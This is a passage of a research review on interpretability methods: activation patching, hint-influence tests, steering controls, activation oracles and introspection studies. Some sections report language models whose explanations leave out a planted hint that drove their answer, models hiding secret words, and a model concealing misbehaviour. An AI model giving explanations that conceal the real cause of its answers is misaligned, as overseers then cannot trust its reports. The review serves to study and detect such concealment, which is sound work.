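Two of the results at the record positions follow largely from the design. In the earliest layer, patching all these positions is close to editing the records in the prompt, so the ratio should be near 1. After the last layer the ratio was exactly 0, presumably because no later layer can carry information from these positions to the answer. Xun contrasts this 0 with the last layer's strong attention to the records, but a patch made after that layer cannot change the layer's input. The ratio's staying high through the second-to-last layer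 is more informative, because it suggests that little of the misleading information had reached other positions by then.

This control tests the patch's position, not its content, because every patch came from a prompt with zeros. Xun tested the content separately by changing the records in the prompt. The table gives the predicted slope as a share of the true slope, averaged over 33 worlds.

| Observational records in the prompt | Share of the true slope |
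|---|---|
| The world's own records | 0.06 |
| Another world's records | 0.19 |
| Own numbers, scrambled to destroy correlations | 0.20 |
| Zeros | 0.38 |

Applied to these averages, the formula for R shows that another world's records produce about 42% of the release that zeros do. Part of the suppression therefore seems to depend on the records being the world's own, although the difference between a world's own records and another's was only marginally significant. The corresponding content control for the patch would be to copy activations from a prompt with another world's records.

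### A reading can move much more than the answer

A lens reading can follow the donor's content even when the patch has little effect on the model's answer. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, showed this with prompts that assign a letter to each of four languages, then give a passage in one of them and ask for that language's letter. Suppose the original prompt has a Japanese passage and a table that lists K for Japanese and Z for Turkish. The donor prompt has a Turkish passage and its own table. If the patch transfers "Turkish", the model should answer Z, which it can find only by applying the original table. Copying the donor's answer would usually give a different letter.

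Mazaheri compared the donor language's letter with the other wrong letters. If patching reduced the model to guessing, it would choose Z, the letter for Turkish, a quarter of the time. The unpatched model seldom chooses Z, so comparing against it would make guessing look like a transfer of "Turkish". A guessing model would choose the other wrong letters just as often as Z, so the difference between them would average zero.

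At layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri patched the whole activation, the attention output alone, or a single head's part of that output. In the Jacobian lens, the donor's language rose in rank about 68-fold with the whole activation, 48-fold with the attention output and 43-fold with the single head. On a log scale, these shifts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 factors of ten) are within about 12% of one another. The patches differed more in their effect on the answer. The whole activation raised the donor letter's margin over the other wrong letters by 2.56, compared with 0.44 for the attention output and 0.35 for the single head, a 7.4-fold difference between the largest and smallest effects. The whole activation switched the answer to the donor language's letter in 29 of 80 pairs, the attention output in 1 and the single head in none.

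The reading did depend on content. The attention patch moved it towards the donor's language 4.9 times as much as it moved the reading for the original language. But the lens is an average over many texts, and in this prompt the later layers still have to turn a language into a letter. The smaller patches also leave most of the original activation unchanged, which probably helps to preserve the original answer. Even within one kind of patch, the shift in the reading correlated only weakly with the shift in the answer (0.27 at most).

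Mazaheri's positive control indicates that the model does use the direction the lens reads, which these results alone might put in doubt. The control patches the whole activation but removes the component along the donor language's lens direction. At layer 39, this reduced the rate of the predicted letter by 0.113 to 0.193, between a third and nearly half of the rate. Removing a random direction, scaled to take away the same amount of the activation, changed the rate by at most 0.013, and removing other languages' directions had almost no effect on average. The model therefore uses what the lens reads, but a large shift in the reading doesn't imply a large effect on the answer. At least half of the effect survived the removal, so other parts of the activation also contribute.

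The choice of donors can affect which components look important. In a second task, where the model tracks objects as they swap places, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four random assignments of donors to prompts. The four assignments gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 components with significant effects, and only 14 components were significant in all four. Most of the unstable results were small effects of individual heads. The 7.4-fold comparison comes from a single assignment, so its exact size is uncertain, but a different assignment is unlikely to eliminate the difference between 29 switched answers and 1.

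## A planted hint and the model's later explanation

After answering a question, a model can usually give reasons for its answer, but it produces them in a separate computation. That computation may draw on whatever led to the answer, or it may construct a plausible justification from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) investigates this by planting a misleading hint as a known cause and using three methods to look for its influence on the explanation.

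### A cause that the explanations leave out

The 2,116 multiple-choice questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" precedes each question, and X is always a wrong option. Each model also answered without the hint, because models tend to choose early options and would choose X about 22% of the time anyway. The hint raised the rate of choosing X by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B.

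The next prompt repeats the question and the hint, gives X as the model's answer and ends "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Only 1.75%, 6.43% and 0.43% of the explanations, respectively, attributed the answer to the hint. These rates may be slightly low because the explanations stop after 48 tokens. A search found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, and in seven of them the text broke off just before the word for the expert.

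An explanation can depend on a hint without naming it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In 55.4% of them, the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The gap between thinking and answers varies widely across models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking and 0.0% of its answers, while the rates for Qwen3.5-27B were 99.3% and 79.9%.

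Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the hint's influence just before the first word of the explanation. Let p be the model's probabilities for that word with the original hint, and p′ its probabilities when the hint names a different wrong option, X′. If an intervention on the activations changes p to p*, its effect is:

Δ = [(p* − p)·u] / [(p′ − p)·u], with u = log p′ − log p

Δ is 0 if the intervention does nothing and 1 if it moves the probabilities as far towards p′ as rewriting the hint does. Rewriting the hint produces only a small divergence between the two distributions, 0.074 nats (identical distributions would give 0). The start of the explanation still depends to some extent on the hint sentence, and the experiments test whether particular activations transmit that dependence.

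The evidence for this is the difference between an intervention on the hint and a control intervention without the hint's content:

specificity = Δ(hint intervention) − Δ(control intervention)

The control term can be far from zero in either direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events by adding a direction to its activations. A random direction, added at the same strength, lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points. When the baseline is the random direction instead of no steering, the upward effect grows from about 17 points to 24, and the downward effect shrinks from about 24 to 18.

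### Ranking components

Component attribution intervenes on a model's attention heads and multilayer perceptrons one at a time and ranks them by their effect, to test whether a few of them account for most of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had a positive control from earlier work with another kind of hint. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of that hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random sets of 24. The random sets contained the same kinds of components from the same layers, so differences between layers alone do not explain the ratio.

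For the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as the matched random sets, which looks almost as good. Components that help produce any fluent text will also rank high. By the paper's own standard, control sets should match the top components in general importance, but the random sets matched them only in layer and kind. Even a reliable ratio of 2.42 would therefore have been weak evidence that these components carry the hint.

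The ratio was also unreliable. Eftekharizadeh had set a power gate, a minimum signal strength that the measurement had to reach on a separate subset of questions. The effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, but it was 0.57 times. The top components had to recover at least twice as much as the random ones, but they recovered 1.85 times as much. Without such a gate, a ratio near 1 could mean either that the effect is spread over many components or that the measurement is too noisy to rank them. Here the noise was larger than the effect, so the result is little evidence for or against a concentrated pathway.

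Eftekharizadeh also rescored the positive control, measuring the effect over the whole sequence instead of at one position. The ratio for the answer fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The whole-sequence score therefore barely detected a pathway that the single-position score had located clearly.

### General and content-specific parts of a patch

The second method copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. On 40 development questions with Qwen3-1.7B, patching from a donor with the original hint gave Δ = 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of rewriting the hint. Patching from a donor whose hint named the other option gave nearly the same value, 0.189. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the answer's computation passes something about the hint to the explanation.

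The average of the two is the general part of the effect, G, and half their difference is the content-specific part, C:

G = (Δ from X′ donor + Δ from X donor) / 2 = 0.1915

C = (Δ from X′ donor − Δ from X donor) / 2 = −0.0025

Δ measures movement towards X′, so a patch that carried the hint's content should have moved the probabilities further when the donor named X′. The actual patch moved them slightly less. The two donors differ only in the option the hint names, so C is a much narrower test of content than a control with an unrelated donor, such as the weather sentence used for rhymes, which differs from the real donor in almost everything.

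The large general part came from a mistake in the comparison. The first version made the no-hint prompt by deleting the hint, so the two prompts no longer lined up token by token. With a 15-token hint, for example, copying activations by token number puts the hint's activations on the first 15 tokens of the question and later activations on the wrong words. The models also encode position when attention compares tokens, so even the right word's activation can't be swapped between positions without changing its effect. Such a patch disturbs the explanation whichever option the donor names.

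Eftekharizadeh fixed this by replacing the hint instead of deleting it. In the neutral version, the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". This version has the same number of tokens, so every later word keeps its position, and the prompt still mentions an expert.

| Version | General part, G | Content-specific part, C |
|---|---|---|
| Hint deleted | 0.1915 | −0.0025 |
| Neutral sentence of equal length | −0.0051 (−0.050 to 0.035) | −0.0009 (−0.020 to 0.011) |
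| Sentence naming a nonexistent option, "(Z)" | −0.0534 (−0.102 to −0.013) | 0.0012 (−0.026 to 0.022) |

When the lengths were equal, the general part disappeared as well. The paper's main text still describes it as clearly nonzero, but the interval in the appendix includes zero. The original 0.19 therefore came from misaligned positions and is not evidence that the patched components matter to the explanation. The interval for C excludes a large transfer of content, but not a transfer in the expected direction about 1% as large as the natural swap.

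The last row shows that a replacement of the right length can still be a poor neutral condition. Recommending an option that doesn't exist is strange enough to affect the computation, and it produced a general part about ten times as large as the neutral sentence's. Even a paraphrase of the expert's sentence that named the same option shifted the output by about 4.5 times the smallest effect the experiment aimed to detect.

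Another way to keep positions aligned is to discard prompts whose lengths don't match. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which replaces drug names with invented variants, keeps a set only if its four names have the same number of tokens and its four prompts do too. This avoids filler text, but it left just 168 sets, and names of matching length may not be typical.

Patching has given a more positive result in a model trained to explain the effect of hints. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change without the hint. A second training term kept its answers close to the original model's. They patched activations between questions that had the same hint but on which the model behaved differently. Across layers and token positions, a patch's effect on the answer correlated strongly with its effect on the explanation (0.89).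 Without the second training term, the correlation was 0.527.

Some positions influence almost any output, which alone would produce a correlation, so the comparison between the two models matters. The higher value suggests that this training makes the answer and the explanation share more computation. It doesn't show that the shared computation carries the hint's content, since both prompts in a pair contain the same hint.

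### A direction that recovers the hint

The third method fits a direction to the hint and then edits the model's activations along it. Eftekharizadeh first tried one direction for all questions, but this failed before any intervention. The hint can name any of up to seven options, and just 20 development questions contained 14 different pairs of X and X′, so no single direction could represent them all.

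The revised method treats an activation as the sum of a part due to the question, a part due to the option that the hint names, and noise. For question i with a hint naming option c:

h(i, c) = α(i) + β(c) + noise

Subtracting the activations for the two hints cancels α(i) and leaves β(X′) − β(X) plus noise. Least squares on four fifths of the questions then gives an estimate of β for each option. For a question in the remaining fifth, the direction v is the estimated β(X′) − β(X), scaled to length 1.

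R² is the share of the squared differences between activations that these estimates predict on questions not used for fitting. The activations come from the last token of the question prompt, where the model gives its answer. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer with the highest R² on separate development questions, so the choice could not favour a layer where an intervention happened to work. The best layers were very early, layer 2 or 3, as expected, since the named option is easiest to recover before the model has transformed it much. A high R² at those layers doesn't show that the explanation uses the information there.

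The first intervention, erasing, removes the activation's component along v, giving h − (h·v)v. The second, replacing, sets that component to its value in the run with the other hint. The table includes a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later under the same rules. The last two columns show Δ as a percentage of the natural swap.

| Model | Effect of hint on answer | R² | Erasing | Replacing |
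|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +68.3 points | 0.938 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | +65.0 points | 0.972 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +63.8 points | 0.955 | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +29.7 points | 0.941 | −0.06% | 0.05% |

R² is nearly the same in the two Llama models, although the hint changes the smaller model's answers less than half as often as the larger model's. So how well a direction recovers the hint is a poor guide to how much the hint influences the model.

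Three of the effects are tiny but have 95% intervals that exclude zero: erasing in Llama-3.2-3B, and replacing in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The interventions rarely changed the written explanation, because the text changes only if a different word becomes the most probable one at some point.

### Scrambled labels and the ratio test

The largest effect, 0.28% in Llama-3.2-3B, passed one control and failed another. The control it passed was erasing a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations, so that it resembled the directions along which they normally vary. In all three draws, this moved the probabilities slightly the other way, and the difference from erasing the fitted direction was significant. With this control alone, the effect would have looked specific to the hint.

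For the second control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option labels separately for each training question and refitted the direction by the same procedure. If the original hints named A and C, the fit might treat them as F and B. Erasing along the scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The remainder was positive in all three draws and significant in two, so some of the effect may be specific to the hint, but this remainder is only about 0.1% of the effect of the natural swap.

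Whether this counts as a pass depends on a ratio:

R = |Δ(control)| / |Δ(hint)|

Passing requires the upper end of the 95% interval for R to be below 0.50, so that the control accounts for clearly less than half of the effect. The threshold is a convention, but Eftekharizadeh fixed it before seeing the test data. For the scrambled directions in Llama-3.2-3B, the upper end was as high as 1.00.

The ratio is unstable when its denominator, the hint's own effect, is near zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, this made the ratio for erasing range from 23 to 124. Eftekharizadeh therefore interprets the ratio only when the interval for the hint's effect excludes zero. In Qwen3-8B, the replacing effect met that condition but was only about 0.01% of the natural swap, and the model failed the overall test.

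Another problem is that the absolute values discard the direction of the control's effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the covariance-matched control failed the ratio test in two of three draws even though it moved the probabilities the opposite way. An opposite effect cannot explain the original one, and the subtraction in the specificity formula handles it correctly. The control's effect also had to lie within 10% of the natural swap in either direction, but this requirement added little to the test because the largest effect of the hint was only 0.28%.

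### What a scrambled direction still contains

Scrambling breaks the link between labels and activations, but the resulting direction can still resemble the original. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this resemblance for a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts). The real direction is the average difference within 128 pairs of contrasting examples. They made 320 controls by reversing each pair with probability one half before averaging.

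Of these scrambled directions, 25.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, while none of 320 ordinary random directions did. Scrambled directions more similar to the real one tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.94). Only four had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.80.

This happens because the pairs differ in similar ways. Random signs cancel much of the shared difference, but they also cancel the unrelated differences, and rescaling what is left to length 1 magnifies it. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help, since both parts shrink at about the same rate. The control can't separate the real direction from alternatives that contain none of the target, though Luo and colleagues don't regard it as invalid for this reason. They recommend reporting the cosines alongside the test.

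The same problem probably affects Eftekharizadeh's control. An R² of 0.955 means that almost all of the variation between hints is accounted for by differences between at most seven option vectors, and these differences span at most six dimensions. A scrambled direction is a weighted sum of the same data, so it lies mostly within that small space. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.4 in six dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in a few thousand. Erasing along a scrambled direction therefore probably removes some information about the hint, so the 61% to 76% figure may overstate how much of the effect is unrelated to the hint.

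The failure is still evidence against a claim about the specific contrast between X and X′, but it is weaker evidence against the broader claim that the explanation depends on something in the space that represents the hint. An edit of equal size along a direction outside that space would be a useful additional control.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a very different result with scrambled labels. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, adding the real direction shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average on held-out questions, while scrambled directions averaged close to zero. This difference is partly due to the type of intervention. Adding a direction and adding its reverse have roughly opposite effects, so the effects of scrambled directions can cancel on average even if many are individually strong. The effects of erasing a direction don't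 cancel this way, because erasing along v and along −v is the same operation.

For steering, comparing the real direction with the strongest scrambled ones is therefore more informative than comparing it with their average. Raj also made this comparison, but used only 20 scrambled directions per setting and treated the comparison as descriptive. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the 95th percentile of the scrambled effects was 4.12, barely below the real direction's 4.23.

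### Edit sizes and the model that passed

The edits in Eftekharizadeh's experiment can differ in size even though all the directions have length 1. Erasing changes the activation by |h·v|, the size of its component along v. Replacing changes it by |(h(X′) − h(X))·v|, the size of the difference between the two runs along v. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits for each direction.

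*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses a scrambled-label control, and matches it to the real intervention in layer, strength, sign and the size of the added vector. Luo and colleagues point out that adding vectors of the same length can still disturb a model by different amounts, so they instead adjust each direction's strength until it changes the next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount.

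In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing along the scrambled directions made edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing along the fitted one, so edit size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. Erasing along the covariance-matched directions made edits about 1.9 times as large. In Qwen3-8B, the controls for erasing made edits 1.5 to 3.5 times as large, which could explain some of their effect.

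Llama-3.2-1B was the only model to pass the whole test, and only for replacing. Its effect was 0.047% of the natural swap (0.020% to 0.075%), and it passed against both kinds of control in all three draws. However, the edit to the fitted direction was nearly three times as large as the edits to the scrambled directions, and about twelve times as large as those to the covariance-matched ones. A larger edit might have a larger effect regardless of its content. In the erasing test, where the model's edits were about equal in size, there was no significant effect.

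The imbalance is largely built into the replacing test. The edit is the difference between the two hints along v, so a direction fitted to that difference will naturally produce the largest edit. A rough calculation suggests that edit size isn't the whole explanation. If effects were proportional to edit size, each control's share of the fitted direction's effect would be about the same as its share of the edit. The scrambled directions received 36% to 39% of the edit but produced 16% to 23% of the effect, and the covariance-matched directions received 8% to 9% of the edit but produced 1% to 4% of the effect. This compares median edits with average effects, so it is only suggestive, and Eftekharizadeh did not rescale any results. A new experiment with equal edits would be a better test.

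Results from the same model also show why a separate test set matters. Erasing had a significant effect of 0.18% on the smaller set of questions used to settle the design, but on the test set the estimate was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

### What the tests leave open

Even with equal edits, the pass could not show that the explanation depends on which option the hint names. The answer stays at X while the hint changes from X to X′, so the hint agrees with the answer in one prompt and contradicts it in the other. An explanation might begin differently just because an expert has contradicted the answer, whichever option the expert preferred. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design can't separate these possibilities. Comparing two hints that both contradict the answer, such as B and C when the answer is A, would be one way to separate them.

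Some models didn't follow the hint on some questions, but the prompt still asked them why they had chosen X, so in those cases the explanation justifies an answer the model didn't give. Eftekharizadeh analysed these cases together with those where the model followed the hint, because the hint affects which group a case falls into, and selecting cases on that basis could bias the comparison. The findings therefore apply only partly to explanations of a model's own choices.

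The direction test also edits only one position in an early layer and leaves the hint in the prompt. Later tokens can still attend to the hint, so the explanation could depend heavily on it without depending on the edited activation. Eftekharizadeh notes more generally that the tests would miss information spread over several positions or encoded nonlinearly.

For these reasons, Eftekharizadeh says only that a failed test did "not establish" a dependence on the hint, never that the dependence is absent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show why this caution is necessary. They looked for the place in DeepSeek-14B where an expert hint changes the answer, not the explanation. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the hinted wrong option with it, so the hint very probably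 caused the change.

They ran seven patching tests, copying activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, to see whether this restored the correct answer more in such cases than in matched controls. Only an initial scan found a positive difference, and it did not recur when they patched the selected sites or tested new questions. The hint clearly influenced the model's answers, but that influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too limited to find it.

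## Describing activations in words when the activations are withheld

Researchers can also pass activations from the model under study (the target model) to a second language model (the reader model) and ask it what they contain. This technique, called activation verbalisation, can produce whole sentences, whereas a probe predicts one property and a lens ranks single words.

The reader can add facts from its own training to what it decodes from the activations, which makes its answers hard to interpret. Suppose the target processes a text about the United States, and the reader, given the activations, answers that the currency is the dollar. The target may have retrieved "dollar", or the activations may contain only "United States" and the reader may have supplied the rest. One control is to give the reader the text instead of the activations, much as a partial-input baseline withholds the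 evidence from a probe.

### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to two methods. Patchscopes copies the activation at the last token into the reader while the reader processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". It needs no training if the reader is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) copies the activations of every token at one layer into a reader trained on questions and answers about activations.

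The test questions covered six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens. The baseline was the same model given the input text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy.

| Target and reader | LIT | Patchscopes | Text, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
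| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, although the scoring favoured them. The baseline model tends to give long answers, which the 20-token limit can cut off. Patchscopes had one attempt for each layer of the reader, and its answer counted as correct if any attempt was correct.

LIT never receives the text, so its answers must come from the activations in some way. To see whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations. When Llama received only these reconstructions and the questions, it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. A model could therefore do this well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, which researchers call text inversion. The experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but success on these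 questions can't rule it out.

### Facts that only one model has learned

A better test uses facts the reader can't supply on its own. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version the attributes fit the names, in another they are shuffled between people, and in a third both the names and the attributes are made up. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes, with Llama as both target and reader.

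| What the target learned | What the reader learned | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | Nothing | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Made-up names and attributes | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made-up names and attributes | The same kind of facts | 0.24 | 0.35 | – |
| Nothing | Made-up names and attributes | 0.27 | 0.37 | – |

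Most of LIT's success on country of origin must have come from associations with the names, because shuffling the attributes reduced its score from 0.72 to 0.03. When the target had learned shuffled attributes, the reader's answers even matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The first row alone would suggest that LIT obtains something from the target that the text lacks, since LIT scored 0.72 for country of origin and the text scored 0.36. LIT's advantage in that row may also partly reflect its shorter answers.

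The zeros in the third row are less conclusive than they look, because the reader could have succeeded only by producing made-up words it had never encountered. A linear probe also averaged only 0.25 on a larger version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so the activations may hold little of this information in an accessible form.

The last row is the clearest negative control. The target had no information about these people, so a reader that reported only information from the target should have scored zero. Both methods scored about as high as when the target had learned such facts. The reader had learned a short list of possible answers, so some of this could be guessing, but guesses wouldn't reflect information from the target either.

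### Newer readers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism in *Activation Oracles* with readers trained on about a million varied examples. They made their own shuffled set of 100 people the readers had never seen, and took activations from targets that had learned the facts but were prompted only with "My name is" and a name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open-weight models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader given the same activations. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

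Often only three to five people shared an attribute, so guessing would usually score around 3% to 5%. The trained targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. The trained readers therefore seem to obtain only a little of the information that only the target contains.

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text fixed and change the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with target models that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. Its readers were natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. When the same prompt was run through three of the target models, one reader gave three different answers, which it could not have done by recovering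 the prompt alone.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found the opposite when the difference between the targets' states was subtler. They collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from solutions to maths problems. The oracle received activations for each fragment after a complete problem and after one with information missing. It gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. This suggests the oracle depended on the words of the fragment, but without a positive control it's hard to know whether the activations at those words encoded the fact that information was missing.

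They also withheld the activations without supplying the text in their place. The target was a Qwen3 model, which tends to refuse or answer falsely on topics censored in China, and the oracle was a fine-tuned version of a Qwen3 model. On Tiananmen and Falun Gong, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened its own censorship. Its true statements about these topics were therefore not evidence of what the target was concealing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, recommends withholding the activations as a standard check.

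The result of a text-only comparison also depends on how capable the text-only model is. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the original oracle and Qwen3-8B to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, more than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 with only the final activation.

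Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.8 identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when it received an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when it received the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. The text therefore contained the information, and the descriptions made it easier for a weaker model to use. Even that benefit might come partly from the NLA rather than from the activations, since the part that writes descriptions is itself a trained language model. A useful control would train the same model to write similar descriptions from text.

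### Self-reports that the input can predict

A model that reports on its own internal states has the same two sources, the input and its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined three studies that had found signs of introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which Eftekharizadeh cites as a precedent for testing explanations against relabelled controls.

In one of the original studies, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to label new sentences. Some labels came from a probe for unethical behaviour. A model could predict these without monitoring its activations, by judging whether a sentence such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something wrong.

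Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on randomly permuted labels. The resulting direction still defines a property of the activations, but that property no longer matches an obvious property of the text. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The model might still have access to its activations but need more examples to learn an arbitrary direction.

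Other labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. For these labels, Singh and colleagues trained probes on the token embeddings, before the first layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, the probes did at least as well as the model, so the task didn't require access to later activations.

They applied a similar baseline to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. That study measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the values into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. The baseline probe received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", which did not indicate that the prompt contained a contradiction.

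| Model | Answer whose strength is predicted | Model's own accuracy | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | The known fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-70B | The contradicting answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | The known fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-27B | The contradicting answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The names alone predict the groups about as well as the model does, perhaps because some names are much more common than others. The comparison isn't a fair test of which learns better, because the probes could learn from up to 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt.

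The third study can't be explained this way, because it changed the activations directly. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a concept's direction to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did, with few false alarms. However, it could have detected only that something was unusual, so Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with text such as "You are obsessed with X".

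Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original result, but they also reported injections on many of these text-only trials. When the options included a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Their reports are therefore not good evidence that they detect changes to their activations specifically. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 80 trials with neither an injection nor a misleading prompt, but models that detected an injection often named the wrong concept, frequently an apple.

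### Predicting what a prompt edit will change

Many of these tests measure whether a reader can recover a fact. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether readers help explain behaviour. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds something unexpected in a model's responses, edits the prompt and samples new responses to see whether the behaviour changes.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced the errors to 1 of 30, so the original names had caused nearly all of them.

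Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims were plausible because the AI agent running the investigation had considered each edit worth testing.

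A predictor then estimated the probability that a claim was true, given the original transcript. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a list of labelled features. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is chance) on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
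|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions made no difference, and the tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target either.

The predictors did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. In one example, the user named no Twitch channel and Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour, but the predictor had doubted that it would matter because the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers.

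The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%). Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to test self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier work with the same two models had found an advantage in self-prediction for planted hints, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

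The finding of no uplift applies to tools that read activations without changing them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. The activations may still contain the causal information in a form that current tools don't extract. The choice of claims may also favour the transcript, since an agent that had read the prompt and the responses proposed every edit and was unlikely to propose one for a cause with no visible sign in the text.

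The result also does not contradict the successes with secret words, where the useful information is absent from the prompt and a reader can therefore reveal something new. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues, under its own definitions, that a monitor with activations can outperform one with the transcript only in such cases. In most CHIVE cases, the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, and the difficulty is recognising that it matters.

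Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, to support claims, for example that a model knew it was concealing misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues write on Anthropic's blog that the tools can still be valuable there, but causal claims based on them are only suggestive. They add that most of these case studies lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

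Karvonen and colleagues used four published NLA case studies to test one defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would otherwise have considered. They gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which could have influenced the wording.

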